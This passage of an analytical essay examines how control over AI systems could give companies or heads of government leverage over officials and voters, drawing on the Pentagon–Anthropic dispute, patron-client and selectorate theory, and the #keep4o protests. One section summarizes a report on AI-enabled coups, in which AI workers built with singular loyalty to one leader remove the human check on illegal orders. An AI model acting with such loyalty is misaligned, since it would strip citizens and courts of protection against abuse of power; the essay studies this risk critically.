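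The six-month phase-out gives a rough idea of how hard it is for the Pentagon to replace the supplier. Goodwin and Salem think such a long phase-out suggests the ban resulted more from institutional pressure than from real fear for national security. But an official can believe a supplier is risky and still need six months to replace it.

### A company that obstructs a state, or a state that punishes a company

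The Pentagon's supporters say a private company is trying to decide how an elected government may fight. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it relies on reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If so, officers might have had to ask a company for permission during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have given up much of Anthropic's leverage.

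Anthropic's supporters see a government punishing a critic. Most of the government's leverage came from its power to make other customers leave. The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. The estimate of lost revenue is Anthropic's own, and the courts blocked some of the measures. But more than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from investors when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

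Both readings are partly right, because each side withheld something and neither got what it wanted. Anthropic lost military work but kept its restrictions. The Pentagon had to go without Claude or use it on terms it disliked, though it retained its freedom of action. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break, which made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the Pentagon.

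The dispute is evidence against the simple claim that institutions won't confront a company whose AI they depend on. The Pentagon relied on Claude, and its leaders attacked the company anyway. They had a strong reason to, since giving way would have meant accepting a limit on military decisions. An inspector who tones down one paragraph of a report on her AI supplier gives up far less, and her decision produces no lawsuit for others to study. Public disputes like this one are therefore weak evidence of how often people quietly yield.

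### Starlink, the International Criminal Court and Cursor

In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and lost their connection. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had not been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson corrected his account to match. Musk also said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, so it is unclear how free he was to agree. Even by Musk's account, he refused a government at war a service that it needed and had to ask him for.

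In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him, and had moved to a Swiss provider. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the account. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The two sides differ over who made the decision. The pressure came from the American government, which can penalise companies that serve people under sanctions. Neither account suggests that Microsoft had its own quarrel with Khan. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* later reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source alternative.

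The dispute over Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, is between companies. After Cursor was bought by SpaceX, which has an AI business that competes with OpenAI's, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. The announcement doesn't establish whether OpenAI carried out the cut-off, but it shows that a customer's access can become insecure because the customer has a new owner, even if its own conduct hasn't changed. The notice of about 11 weeks gave Cursor time to move its users to other models.

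### The privatization-dependency loop

Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, argue that leverage over a state can build on itself. They call the process the privatization-dependency loop, and it has four steps:

1. A public agency outsources a complex task to a company with better technology.
2. The agency comes to depend on the company's infrastructure and expertise.
3. This dependence gives the company political leverage.
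4. The company uses its leverage to gain more influence over the next round of outsourcing, and the process starts again.

States have relied on powerful companies before. In the early twentieth century the United Fruit Company built railways and ports across Central America and meddled in the region's politics, and oil companies supplied governments with much of what they knew about oil. Späth and Molinero Junior think the big technology companies differ because their systems span every area of policy at once and because government offices now do their daily work inside them. Although United Fruit could influence Washington, the US government did not rely on the company to keep its records. Technology companies also shape what officials know, through systems too complex for oversight agencies to audit meaningfully.

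The Anthropic dispute fits the first two steps well. The third is doubtful, and the fourth did not hold, at least for Anthropic, which lost business in the next round. Späth and Molinero Junior could answer that the work went to other AI companies, so the government still depends on the industry. That may be true, but a loop that continues whichever company wins is hard to test, and it gives no single controller much power unless the suppliers act together. They did not act together in this case. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and much of the government's strength came from its ability to play suppliers off against each other.

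Officials can partly audit these systems, since the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. Such tests can catch poor performance but may miss a bias that appears only in rare situations, and Michael's memo described the model as a "black box".

Starlink is a better example of the loop. In June 2023, less than a year after the attack on Sevastopol, the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine. After learning that it could not count on Musk's goodwill, the American government bought more from his company, on firmer terms. The International Criminal Court instead looked for a new supplier. This difference fits Emerson's theory, because office software has good substitutes, while Starlink had almost no equal in 2023.

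### Four ways that states and companies affect each other's power

The loop describes companies gaining at the state's expense. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object to treating the relationship between states and AI companies as zero-sum. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other side does. A state can strengthen or weaken a company, and a company can strengthen or weaken a state. This gives four modes, and they list political, economic and technical mechanisms for each.

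| Mode | Examples from Singh and Reuel | Examples from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| State strengthens company | Subsidies, priority access to chips and energy | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic |
| State weakens company | Fines, export controls, compulsory audits | The supply chain risk designation |
| Company strengthens state | Military tools, surveillance, better public services | Claude in military systems, Starlink in Ukraine |
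| Company weakens state | Resisting regulation, threatening to relocate, keeping models closed | Anthropic's two restrictions, Musk's refusal over Crimea |

The Anthropic dispute appears in every row, which supports Singh and Reuel's claim that these relationships are fluid. Within a single year, the government vetted the company, paid it, tried to cripple it and discussed Mythos with it. But the framework can only be used to classify events, not to predict which side will prevail, and some cases do not fit it. The Cursor case involves no state, and in the case of Khan's email, one state used a company's services to pressure a court that many other states had set up.

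More seriously, the framework treats the state as one actor. Anthropic's restrictions limited the Pentagon, but a ban on mass surveillance might protect citizens without weakening Congress or the courts. In Lin's ruling, one part of the state restrained another. Anyone worried about formal checks needs to know which part of a government gains power, and a total for the whole state can't show that.

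### Are governments still the stronger party?

Governments command police and armies, write the law, and are often among a company's largest customers. Singh and Reuel list many ways governments can use this power, including breaking up monopolies, restricting access to chips and cutting data centres off from the electricity grid. They also cite research by Coroado, who does not expect technology companies to replace states. On this view, there is little reason to worry about company heads, because a president who can damage a company worth more than a trillion dollars with a social media post has little to fear from it.

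This objection is largely right for the American government and companies based in the United States, but it has limits even there. The Pentagon could order Claude's removal but could not make the replacement work immediately. A government could also compel a company to hand over its current model more easily than it could compel the company's researchers to build a better one. Courts can also stop officials from using the state's power unlawfully, as Lin did.

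The objection is weaker for smaller governments. Singh and Reuel note that the technology industry contributed 17.7% of Singapore's economic output in 2024, and they suggest that companies might deter strict oversight there by threatening to move.

Even where governments are clearly stronger than AI companies, formal checks on power may not be safe, because the person who controls the AI systems may be a head of government. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, officials who answer to the president, rather than the company, would have decided whether Claude could be used for surveillance. Those officials would have had to obey the law, but they would also have been the first to interpret it. Goodwin and Salem, who want Congress to legislate on such uses, worry that a company's resolve rather than a legal safeguard kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. This concern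 applies whichever side one favours, because neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary can substitute for a legislature.

Trump's order of 27 February showed how far a president's control over AI can already reach. It applied to every federal agency, including some whose job is oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, told its staff to make Claude inaccessible, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. The order did not target Congress or the courts, but one way they could get Claude was through the General Services Administration, an executive agency that had agreed in 2025 to supply it to all three branches. That agency suspended its own Anthropic models on the day of the order. Nobody has shown that Trump meant to weaken these bodies. They could turn to other models, but they would not have that choice if a president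 controlled the only adequate system.

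## How dependence makes officials loyal

A controller with leverage over an agency may still fail to influence it. Research on villages, party machines and dictatorships helps explain when an official becomes loyal, putting the controller's interest before her office or her own judgement. It suggests that loyalty depends on how valuable a benefit is, how many other people receive it, and how freely the giver can take it away.

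### Patrons and clients

Scott (1972), in *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia*, described the patron–client tie as a largely instrumental friendship between two people of unequal standing. The patron uses his influence and resources to protect or benefit the client, who gives general support and personal services in return. A landlord might lend a tenant seed after a bad harvest, and the tenant might later vote as the landlord asks and help at his daughter's wedding. They don't specify exactly how much support the tenant owes for the seed. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, found no generally accepted definition of the term, but many definitions share four elements: the tie links two parties, each gives on condition that the other does, one ranks above the other, and the exchange continues over time.

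A bribe buys a particular act, so an inspector who takes $5,000 to overlook a fault has no reason to help the same firm next year unless it pays again. A contract states what each side owes, and a court can enforce it, whereas most patron–client ties rest on loose, unspoken expectations. Friends also have loose expectations of each other, but they are roughly equal and can stay friends when one of them has nothing to give. Patrons and clients may still like each other. Scott thought real affection was compatible with a tie that began in unequal power, because affection makes the inequality easier to accept.

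When a public agency buys an AI system, the contract obliges the supplier to provide most of what the agency gets. The supplier can act as a patron only in matters the contract leaves to its discretion. These may include whether the agency gets a new model in March or September, whether the supplier's engineers help with an awkward problem, and whether the agency gets an exception to the usage policy. If the contract settled all of these, the supplier would have no favors to grant. Likewise, a ministry with a statutory right to use the state's AI system owes the president nothing for that access.

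However, politicians can make an entitlement look like a gift. Scott noted that members of the US Congress spend much of their time claiming personal credit for decisions that help their constituents, whether or not they had any part in them. Cabinet ministers in Malaysia toured the country with government cheques for mosques and temples. A head of government could visit a hospital to announce its new diagnostic AI model, even if a committee had approved the purchase months before.

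According to Hicken, early scholars of clientelism stressed face-to-face dealings, and most officials who use an AI model will never meet the person who controls it. But Scott also wrote about brokers, whose main resource is their connections to other people. A company's head of government sales or a president's technology adviser could act as a broker by deciding whose requests reach the controller. A patron-client tie is therefore most likely to form with senior officials who know the controller or someone close to him. It probably won't form with a clerk who only types questions into a chatbot.

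### Four reasons to be loyal

The mildest reason is gratitude. A health minister whose department received an early model during an epidemic may feel that she owes its maker something. Scott thought this sense of debt is a strong moral force in most communities because neighbours also expect the client to honour it. In a ministry, gift rules and colleagues' disapproval discourage officials from repaying such debts, so gratitude alone may get the maker little more than a quick reply to a phone call.

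Officials also have an interest in continued access. A director who has cleared her backlog with a staff-saving tool will want next year's version, especially if the treasury has since abolished the clerks' posts. Some benefits are personal. Suppose a junior minister prepares for cabinet with a restricted model, and his colleagues attribute the quality of his papers to his own ability. Losing the model might prevent his next promotion, even if it hardly affected his department. An ethics officer who looked for suspicious payments would find none, because the benefit is to his reputation.

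Officials have more reason to fear losing an AI system when others will keep it. A financial regulator that loses a model nobody else can use goes back to working as it did before, but if the banks it supervises keep the model, the regulator falls behind them. Whoever controls the model can create this fear without threatening anyone, by letting users know that only some of them will get the next version.

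Finally, an official and a controller may both be open to blame for the same failure. If a system has wrongly refused thousands of claims, an inquiry would hurt both the official who approved it and the company that built it, so both have reason to discourage one. The controller may also know what the official asked the system. A minister who asked how to bury an embarrassing report would not want the question published. Whether the controller can read such questions depends on how the system is set up. Anthropic, for example, requires data retention in its cyber programme but could not see what officials typed into Claude on Pentagon systems. A head of government who runs the state's own AI system may face no such barrier. This source of loyalty can outlast the others, since an official who has changed supplier no longer needs the old one but may still fear its records.

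Taking away an established benefit can backfire. Scott pointed out that many peasant uprisings in medieval Europe began when lords responded to hard times by revoking small rights, such as gathering leftover grain or grazing animals on common land. The revolts generally failed, but they served as a lesson to neighbouring lords. A controller who cut off a popular tool to punish one agency might similarly push the others to look for a new supplier together.

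### The loyalty norm

The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues modeled the logic of exclusion mathematically in their *selectorate theory*. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. Where elections are rigged, the selectorate may include every adult in the country, while the winning coalition is a few dozen generals and party bosses. The leader rewards the coalition with private benefits, and its members have to decide whether to stay loyal or back a challenger.

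A challenger cannot bind himself to keep the people who help him. Once in power, he can pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate, so in the simplest version of the theory a defector's chance of a place in it is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. When that chance is low, coalition members stick with their current leader, a pattern known as the loyalty norm.

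To apply this to AI, let S be the number of officials eligible for a favour, such as the use of a restricted model, and W the number who receive it. Suppose the favour is worth 100 to each recipient, the present controller keeps providing it to loyal recipients, and a successor would choose recipients at random. If 50 of 1,000 eligible officials receive the favour, a defector has a 5% chance of keeping it, so defecting has an expected value of 5, compared with 100 for staying loyal. If 500 receive it, the expected value of defecting rises to 50.

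| Eligible (S) | Receiving (W) | Defector's chance (W/S) | Value of defecting | Loss from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 1 | 99 |

Access makes officials most loyal when it is scarce and the controller can choose freely who gets it. It does not create this loyalty if it is open to all and the controller cannot shut out individuals who annoy him. Making more people eligible without admitting more of them strengthens the loyalty of those who already have access. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* explains that a larger selectorate makes supporters more afraid of exclusion, which lets leaders do less for them and still survive. A programme that invites every agency in the country to apply but admits only a handful could have this effect, even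 if it looks open.

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, shows in one example how much the leader saves. Suppose he has a budget of 5,000 and needs 50 supporters out of 1,000. A challenger who spent the whole budget could give 100 to each of his own 50 supporters, but a defector has only a 5% chance of being one of them, so the promise is worth 5 to him. The leader can beat it by giving each of his supporters slightly more than 5, which takes about 250 and leaves him about 4,750. If he needed 500 supporters, a challenger could give each of his own 10, and a defector would have a 50% chance of being included, so the promise would again be worth 5. But the leader would have to pay 500 people, for a total of about 2,500. An AI controller might take his savings as higher prices or poor service that his clients put up with.

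Unlike money, a trained model can be shared with more people without taking it from anyone else, as long as its controller has enough computing power. He therefore doesn't need to keep the winning coalition (W) small to save money. He may still restrict access because the model is dangerous, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their cyber models, or because he wants people to depend on him. The recipients have the same reason to be loyal in either case.

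The table leaves out the possibility that a challenger rewards defectors immediately. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, include it. In their model, a healthy and well-established leader has an advantage over a challenger equal to

δ × (1 − W/S) × (V − U)

V is what coalition members receive in the long run, U is what everyone else receives, and δ is the weight supporters give the long run compared with today. If V − U is 100 and δ is 0.8, a challenger must outbid the leader by 76 today when 50 of 1,000 people are in the coalition. The margin falls to 40 when 500 are in it, and to zero when all of them are.

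Even very exclusive access to a restricted AI model creates little loyalty among officials if an ordinary subscriber's model is nearly as good. Good open-weight models probably keep the difference small for most office work.

Clients stay loyal only if they also expect their patron to last. If a leader has probability h of surviving into the next period, his advantage is proportional to h, so a leader with an even chance of surviving has half the hold on his supporters that he would have if he were certain to survive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with data on the illnesses of national leaders. Leaders close to death were much more likely to lose power before they died, especially where the winning coalition was small. Economic growth improved under ailing leaders, which counts against the rival explanation that they fell because they governed badly. By analogy, officials may feel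 less bound to a president in his last year of office, or to a company that is losing its technical lead.

Officials also need to find the controller reliable. If a controller drops people on a whim, and loyal officials keep their access only 60% of the time, their loss from defecting in the table's first row falls from 95 to 55. A controller who wants loyalty therefore needs both the freedom to exclude people and a reputation for not excluding loyal officials.

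This account fits heads of government better than heads of companies. A president needs some officials' support to stay in office, and a successor would inherit the state's AI system and the power to decide who uses it. The head of an AI company answers to a board and investors and does not need officials' support to keep his job, although their restraint may spare his company from regulation. An official who falls out with one company can also go to a competitor, which would probably want her business and would not choose its customers at random. While such competitors exist, W/S greatly understates her prospects.

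### Loyalty and competence

Rulers who choose subordinates for their loyalty often get bad work from them. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, *Dictators and Their Viziers*. In the model, a competent vizier, or chief adviser, is better at telling a strong plot against the ruler from a weak one. He therefore knows when betrayal would benefit him, so a vulnerable ruler may prefer a mediocre adviser. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. In later work, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression raises the stakes of losing power, so rulers put even more weight on loyalty, which leads to worse decisions.

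*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) links subordinates' loyalty to their options elsewhere. The intuition is that an able official is useful to whoever governs next, so she has less to fear from her patron's fall. If a post is worth 100 and a successor would keep her with a probability of 60%, she can expect 60 from defecting, while a mediocre colleague who must compete with everyone else for a post can expect 5.

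AI might let a ruler get both loyalty and good work from the same official. Suppose an able but independent candidate would do work worth 90 to a president, a weak but loyal one would do work worth 40, and the president values loyalty at 30. He appoints the able candidate. Now suppose an AI system raises the able candidate's work to 95 and the weak one's to 80. The gap in quality shrinks from 50 to 15, which is less than the value he places on loyalty, so he appoints the loyalist. The loyalist also has a new reason to be loyal, because his work would visibly fall back to 40 without the system.

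The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the reason Egorov and Sonin gave for fearing competent advisers, which is that they can tell whether a ruler is about to fall. An AI system good enough to run a ministry could probably give a mediocre minister the same knowledge. The president could have the system refuse such questions, but a minister who gets no frank political advice will make more mistakes. Weak appointees may also fail to notice when the system is wrong, and somebody still has to decide what to do when an engineer says that its brief on flood defences is mistaken.

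AI could also make able officials more loyal. If it made everyone about equally useful, a successor would have less reason to keep the able ones, and their chance of a place would fall towards W/S. AI seems likely to ease the trade-off between loyalty and ability in routine administration, but much less in posts such as head of the security service, where rulers worry most about betrayal. Company heads gain less from this than presidents because they do not appoint officials, though they could still help a friendly official look able enough for promotion.

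### Use without visible loyalty

Some American agencies already have privileged access to frontier models, reportedly including the National Security Agency, which has used Anthropic's Mythos. Accounts of these cases contain no evidence that access has made officials loyal, such as an official dropping a finding, delaying a rule or changing a vote to keep a model.

The National Security Agency's case is, if anything, evidence against the idea that dependence makes officials loyal. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which continued its dispute with Anthropic while the agency was reportedly using the company's model. Some of the agency's staff may have argued privately for a settlement, but if so, they did not get one.

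Selectorate theory would predict different degrees of loyalty from these arrangements. The 2025 agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government should have made hardly anyone loyal, because it offered access so widely. Anthropic's Specialized Access is much scarcer, which makes patronage easier, but the company shares the choice of recipients with the US government. OpenAI promised GPT-6 Cyber to every approved customer in its tier for advanced security work, so customers have little reason to compete for the company's favour once they are approved, although approval is itself a favour that OpenAI can refuse.

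To detect whether access to an AI system makes officials loyal to the group that controls it, a researcher would have to compare how officials treated the group before and after they gained access, then compare that change with the conduct of similar officials who never had access. Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because the group may prefer to give access to officials who already agree with it.

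### Whether a controller needs clients at all

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that someone who controls good enough AI may not need human supporters. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. This spreads power through society, and ordinary people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been an important check on rulers. AI workers could remove that check if they were built to obey one person or a small group, which the report calls singular loyalty. A ruler would not have to earn and keep their allegiance, as with human soldiers.

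The report expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law and does not assume they will be slavishly loyal by default, but it gives several reasons why this pressure might fail. Leaders would like obedient systems even if they have no plans for a coup, and they already have the authority to push for them. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when, for example, a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. In a war or a pandemic, there might be little time to argue about it. In one of the report's scenarios, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

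Exclusive access to AI could have a similar effect without any robots in the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect fewer organisations to build frontier AI as costs rise, AI speeds up AI research and governments perhaps merge projects for security. Within each project, managers would restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive or head of state might demand an exemption. Once AI could do the research, human researchers would no longer need access. A few people could then have far better help with strategy, persuasion and hacking than anyone who might oppose them. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines.

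Owners of capital have always needed other people's labour and skills. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) suggests that capable AI and humanoid robots could end this mutual dependence, an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. Elites would then have less reason to support public education, for instance. He also expects dominant AI firms to be able to harm firms they dislike by denying them critical applications. Patrons have similar power over their dependents, but only while those dependents still have something to lose.

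The replacement argument is strong for very advanced AI but weak for the years before it arrives. Forethought says the risks it describes depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Until machines can take over, a controller needs people for their legal authority as well as their labour. A bill needs the votes of legislators, a purchase needs the signature of an authorised official, and a court order needs a judge. AI can draft these documents, but under present law only people can give them legal force. Even in the report's scenario of a popular president who fills the executive branch with loyal AI systems, the judiciary has to permit the automation and does so under pressure from him, so judges' independence matters before the systems are in place.

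Automation might even strengthen a ruler's hold over the people he still needs. Suppose a president once needed the cooperation of 500 of his 1,000 senior officials, and AI reduces that number to 50. If he rewards only those he needs, the value of defecting in the earlier example falls from 50 to 5. This assumes that officials are interchangeable, which is often untrue. A constitutional judge with life tenure may hold the deciding vote, and because the president cannot replace her, she can hold out in a way that an ordinary member of a winning coalition cannot.

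Davidson and his co-authors could answer that signatures matter only while somebody enforces them. They point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler whose machines gave him that much force could ignore the judge's ruling. But to get the machines, he would first need people to fund them, buy them and approve their design. Officials who already depended on him would be the most likely to agree.

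Officials whose patron is about to automate their jobs would also have a reason to refuse him. A client stays loyal because she expects her rewards to continue, and such a patron cannot convincingly promise that. If she thought she had a 20% chance of keeping her place under him and a 5% chance under a rival who needed people, defecting would lower her chances by 15 percentage points, compared with 95 if her place under him were certain. But she would have to see the change coming and persuade others to refuse with her, because a ruler who needs only one signature can ask someone else for it.

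## Users as a political constituency

A controller can win over officials one at a time, but almost none of his AI system's users will meet him or get a personal favour from him. They could still protect him from oversight if they valued the system enough to vote against politicians who threatened it. A legislator who did not need the system herself might then leave him alone because her constituents needed it.

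### Platform power

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) uses the term platform power for the political influence of very large companies, such as Amazon, Google and Uber, that set the terms on which many consumers get goods, services or information. This power rests on politicians' fear that voters will punish anyone who interferes with something they use every day. The company may not have to do anything, because politicians expect this reaction and drop the proposal. Older theories held that businesses influence politicians by lobbying and donating, or because politicians fear that firms will invest elsewhere.

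Culpepper and Thelen argue that the largest platforms are unusual because consumers both depend on them and like them. Dependence alone doesn't turn users into a political constituency for a company. People depend on their electricity company but rarely love it, and they want the state to keep its prices down. They may love Lego, but they can live without it.

This support can break down when the company's interests visibly clash with its users', as when Facebook users learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data. It can also break down when an event makes people think as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, for example, the largest trade union released comic videos suggesting that Uber's business relied on drivers who dodged the taxes that pay for nursing homes. The videos had over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument.

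Users also need to vote where the company is regulated. Airbnb struggled against New York's rules partly because most of its customers lived elsewhere. Similarly, an AI company's foreign users can't vote against a member of Congress. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and independent regulators to feel less pressure from users than elected politicians do. For example, India's telecoms regulator ruled against Facebook's free but restricted internet service in 2016, although Facebook had spent $45 million promoting it.

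Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to illustrate their theory and do not claim to have tested it systematically. They also accept that consumers have little reason to oppose a rule that leaves a service as convenient as before. A law that let inspectors examine an AI developer's safety records would change nothing that users see. Users would probably resist it only if the company persuaded them that the law threatened their chatbot.

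### Uber and TikTok

In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed temporarily capping the fleet growth of large ride-hailing companies at 1% a year. Uber had 2 million members in the city and was gaining 25,000 a week, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015). The company added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed almost no available cars. It also asked users to email the mayor and offered free rides to protests, as Quartz reported. Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with Uber. The day before the council was due to vote, the city dropped the cap for the time being and settled for a four-month study, according to Kokalitcheva's *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor* (2015).

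De Blasio's poll ratings slipped over the summer. Fortune (2015) cites an aide who attributed much of the decline to Uber's campaign, though backing down may also have hurt the mayor.

Uber's victory lasted three years, until the council voted 39 to 6 in August 2018 to freeze new registrations for 12 months (Fleishman, 2018, *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*). Ride-hailing was still popular, but WRAL describes a shift in the city's politics after public complaints about discrimination and other problems that Uber had largely caused itself. Union members cheered the mayor at a rally for the bill.

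TikTok tried a similar campaign in March 2024 against a bill that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The company sent adult users push notifications urging them to "stop a TikTok shutdown". Users who entered their zip code got their representative's office number to call, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House of Representatives Overwhelmingly Passes Bill Aimed at TikTok*. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, about half the country's population, whereas Uber's members had made up roughly a quarter of New York's. Calls flooded congressional offices. The House nevertheless passed the bill 352 to 65 a week after its introduction, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, according to News From The States (2024).

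The opponents' arguments explain the outcomes of these fights better than the number of users or the severity of the threat to them, neither of which was decisive. TikTok's users stood to lose the whole app, while Uber's faced only longer waits. But TikTok's opponents had a strong argument to make to citizens, that the app was a national security threat because ByteDance was beholden to the Chinese government. De Blasio could talk about traffic, but his critics accused him of serving taxi owners who had donated to his campaign.

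TikTok's message was also easier to attack, and its campaign may have helped the bill. The message warned of a "total ban", although the bill allowed a sale instead, and one congressional aide told Bochen Han of the *South China Morning Post* that this was "straight-up disinformation". The campaign also showed that a company suspected of being able to manipulate American politics could fill Congress's phone lines in a day.

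The TikTok bill that the House passed became law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture took over TikTok's American business a year later. He had said he had a "warm spot" for the app and credited it with helping him among young voters. TikTok's users may therefore have helped delay enforcement of a law they had failed to stop, though Trump also wanted a deal with China.

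### The GPT-4o protests

ChatGPT users organised without prompting from OpenAI. On 7 August 2025, the company released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model that most people had been using in ChatGPT for more than a year. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts that used a protest hashtag in the nine days around the model's withdrawal. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and 27% described emotional attachment. Some people wrote of grief for a friend. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were 1.85 times as likely as others to use the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to protest in public, so the sample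 shows what the protesters valued but not how common their feelings were among users.

Six months after its first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o, OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement called this a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some fans threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). OpenAI still withdrew the model. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and found that activity peaked around this second withdrawal, above its August level.

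A louder protest achieved less because OpenAI had more to offer other users. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that it had made newer models warmer and added ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In Emerson's terms, most users now had a good enough alternative. The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of that group. Even so, few people were left to defend GPT-4o.

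Naito (2025) argued from the first protest, in *The GPT-4o Shock*, that once people are attached to a model, companies and regulators have less time to change it before users treat any change as the loss of a companion. His evidence was 150 posts from 48 hours, which he coded himself with help from a language model. He found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, but so small a sample of people already reacting to the news can't establish how attachment limits regulation. The second withdrawal suggests that the limit can be temporary, at least for a company that prepares a replacement. A regulator that ordered a model's removal might have a harder time, because it has no replacement to offer and the company could take the users' side.

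### How many users are attached

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. By February 2026 the company counted more than 900 million weekly users. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own definition and detection methods, and the company has an interest in finding few such users. It also leaves out people who aren't emotionally attached to ChatGPT but would struggle to do their jobs without it.

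In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day reported greater emotional dependence and more loneliness. But participants chose how long to use it, so those who were already lonely or dependent may have used it more.

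The posts Wu analysed suggest why committed users found GPT-4o hard to replace. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 28% said nothing else was equivalent, and 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. Only 2% of all the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. These figures are tentative because a language model coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

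### Attachment to a model, a product or its owner

The #keep4o protesters loved the model but were furious with OpenAI, the company that owned it. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for continued access to the model. One user in Lai's study told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the withdrawal "feels cruel, Sam". Such users might support a law that made companies keep old models available.

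Users' attachment to a product is more politically useful to the company that owns it than attachment to a particular model or executive. Someone who has kept years of notes and conversations in ChatGPT may not care which model answers, but would object to a rule that took the service away. Similarly, Uber's passengers didn't have to admire its chief executive to resent a rule that would make them wait longer for a car.

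Loyalty to the owner himself would protect him most, since it could survive a change of product and extend to inquiries unrelated to users. Such loyalty is probably rare among AI companies' customers but is common in politics. A president who provided a popular state AI system could add its users' self-interest to his supporters' existing loyalty. If a court suspended the system because it was spying on people, he could accuse the judges of taking away help with tax returns and medical appointments. Adult citizens who used the system could also vote in his country, unlike most of an AI company's users. However, a compulsory state system might end up like the electricity company, which people need but want someone to control.

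### What polls say about regulation

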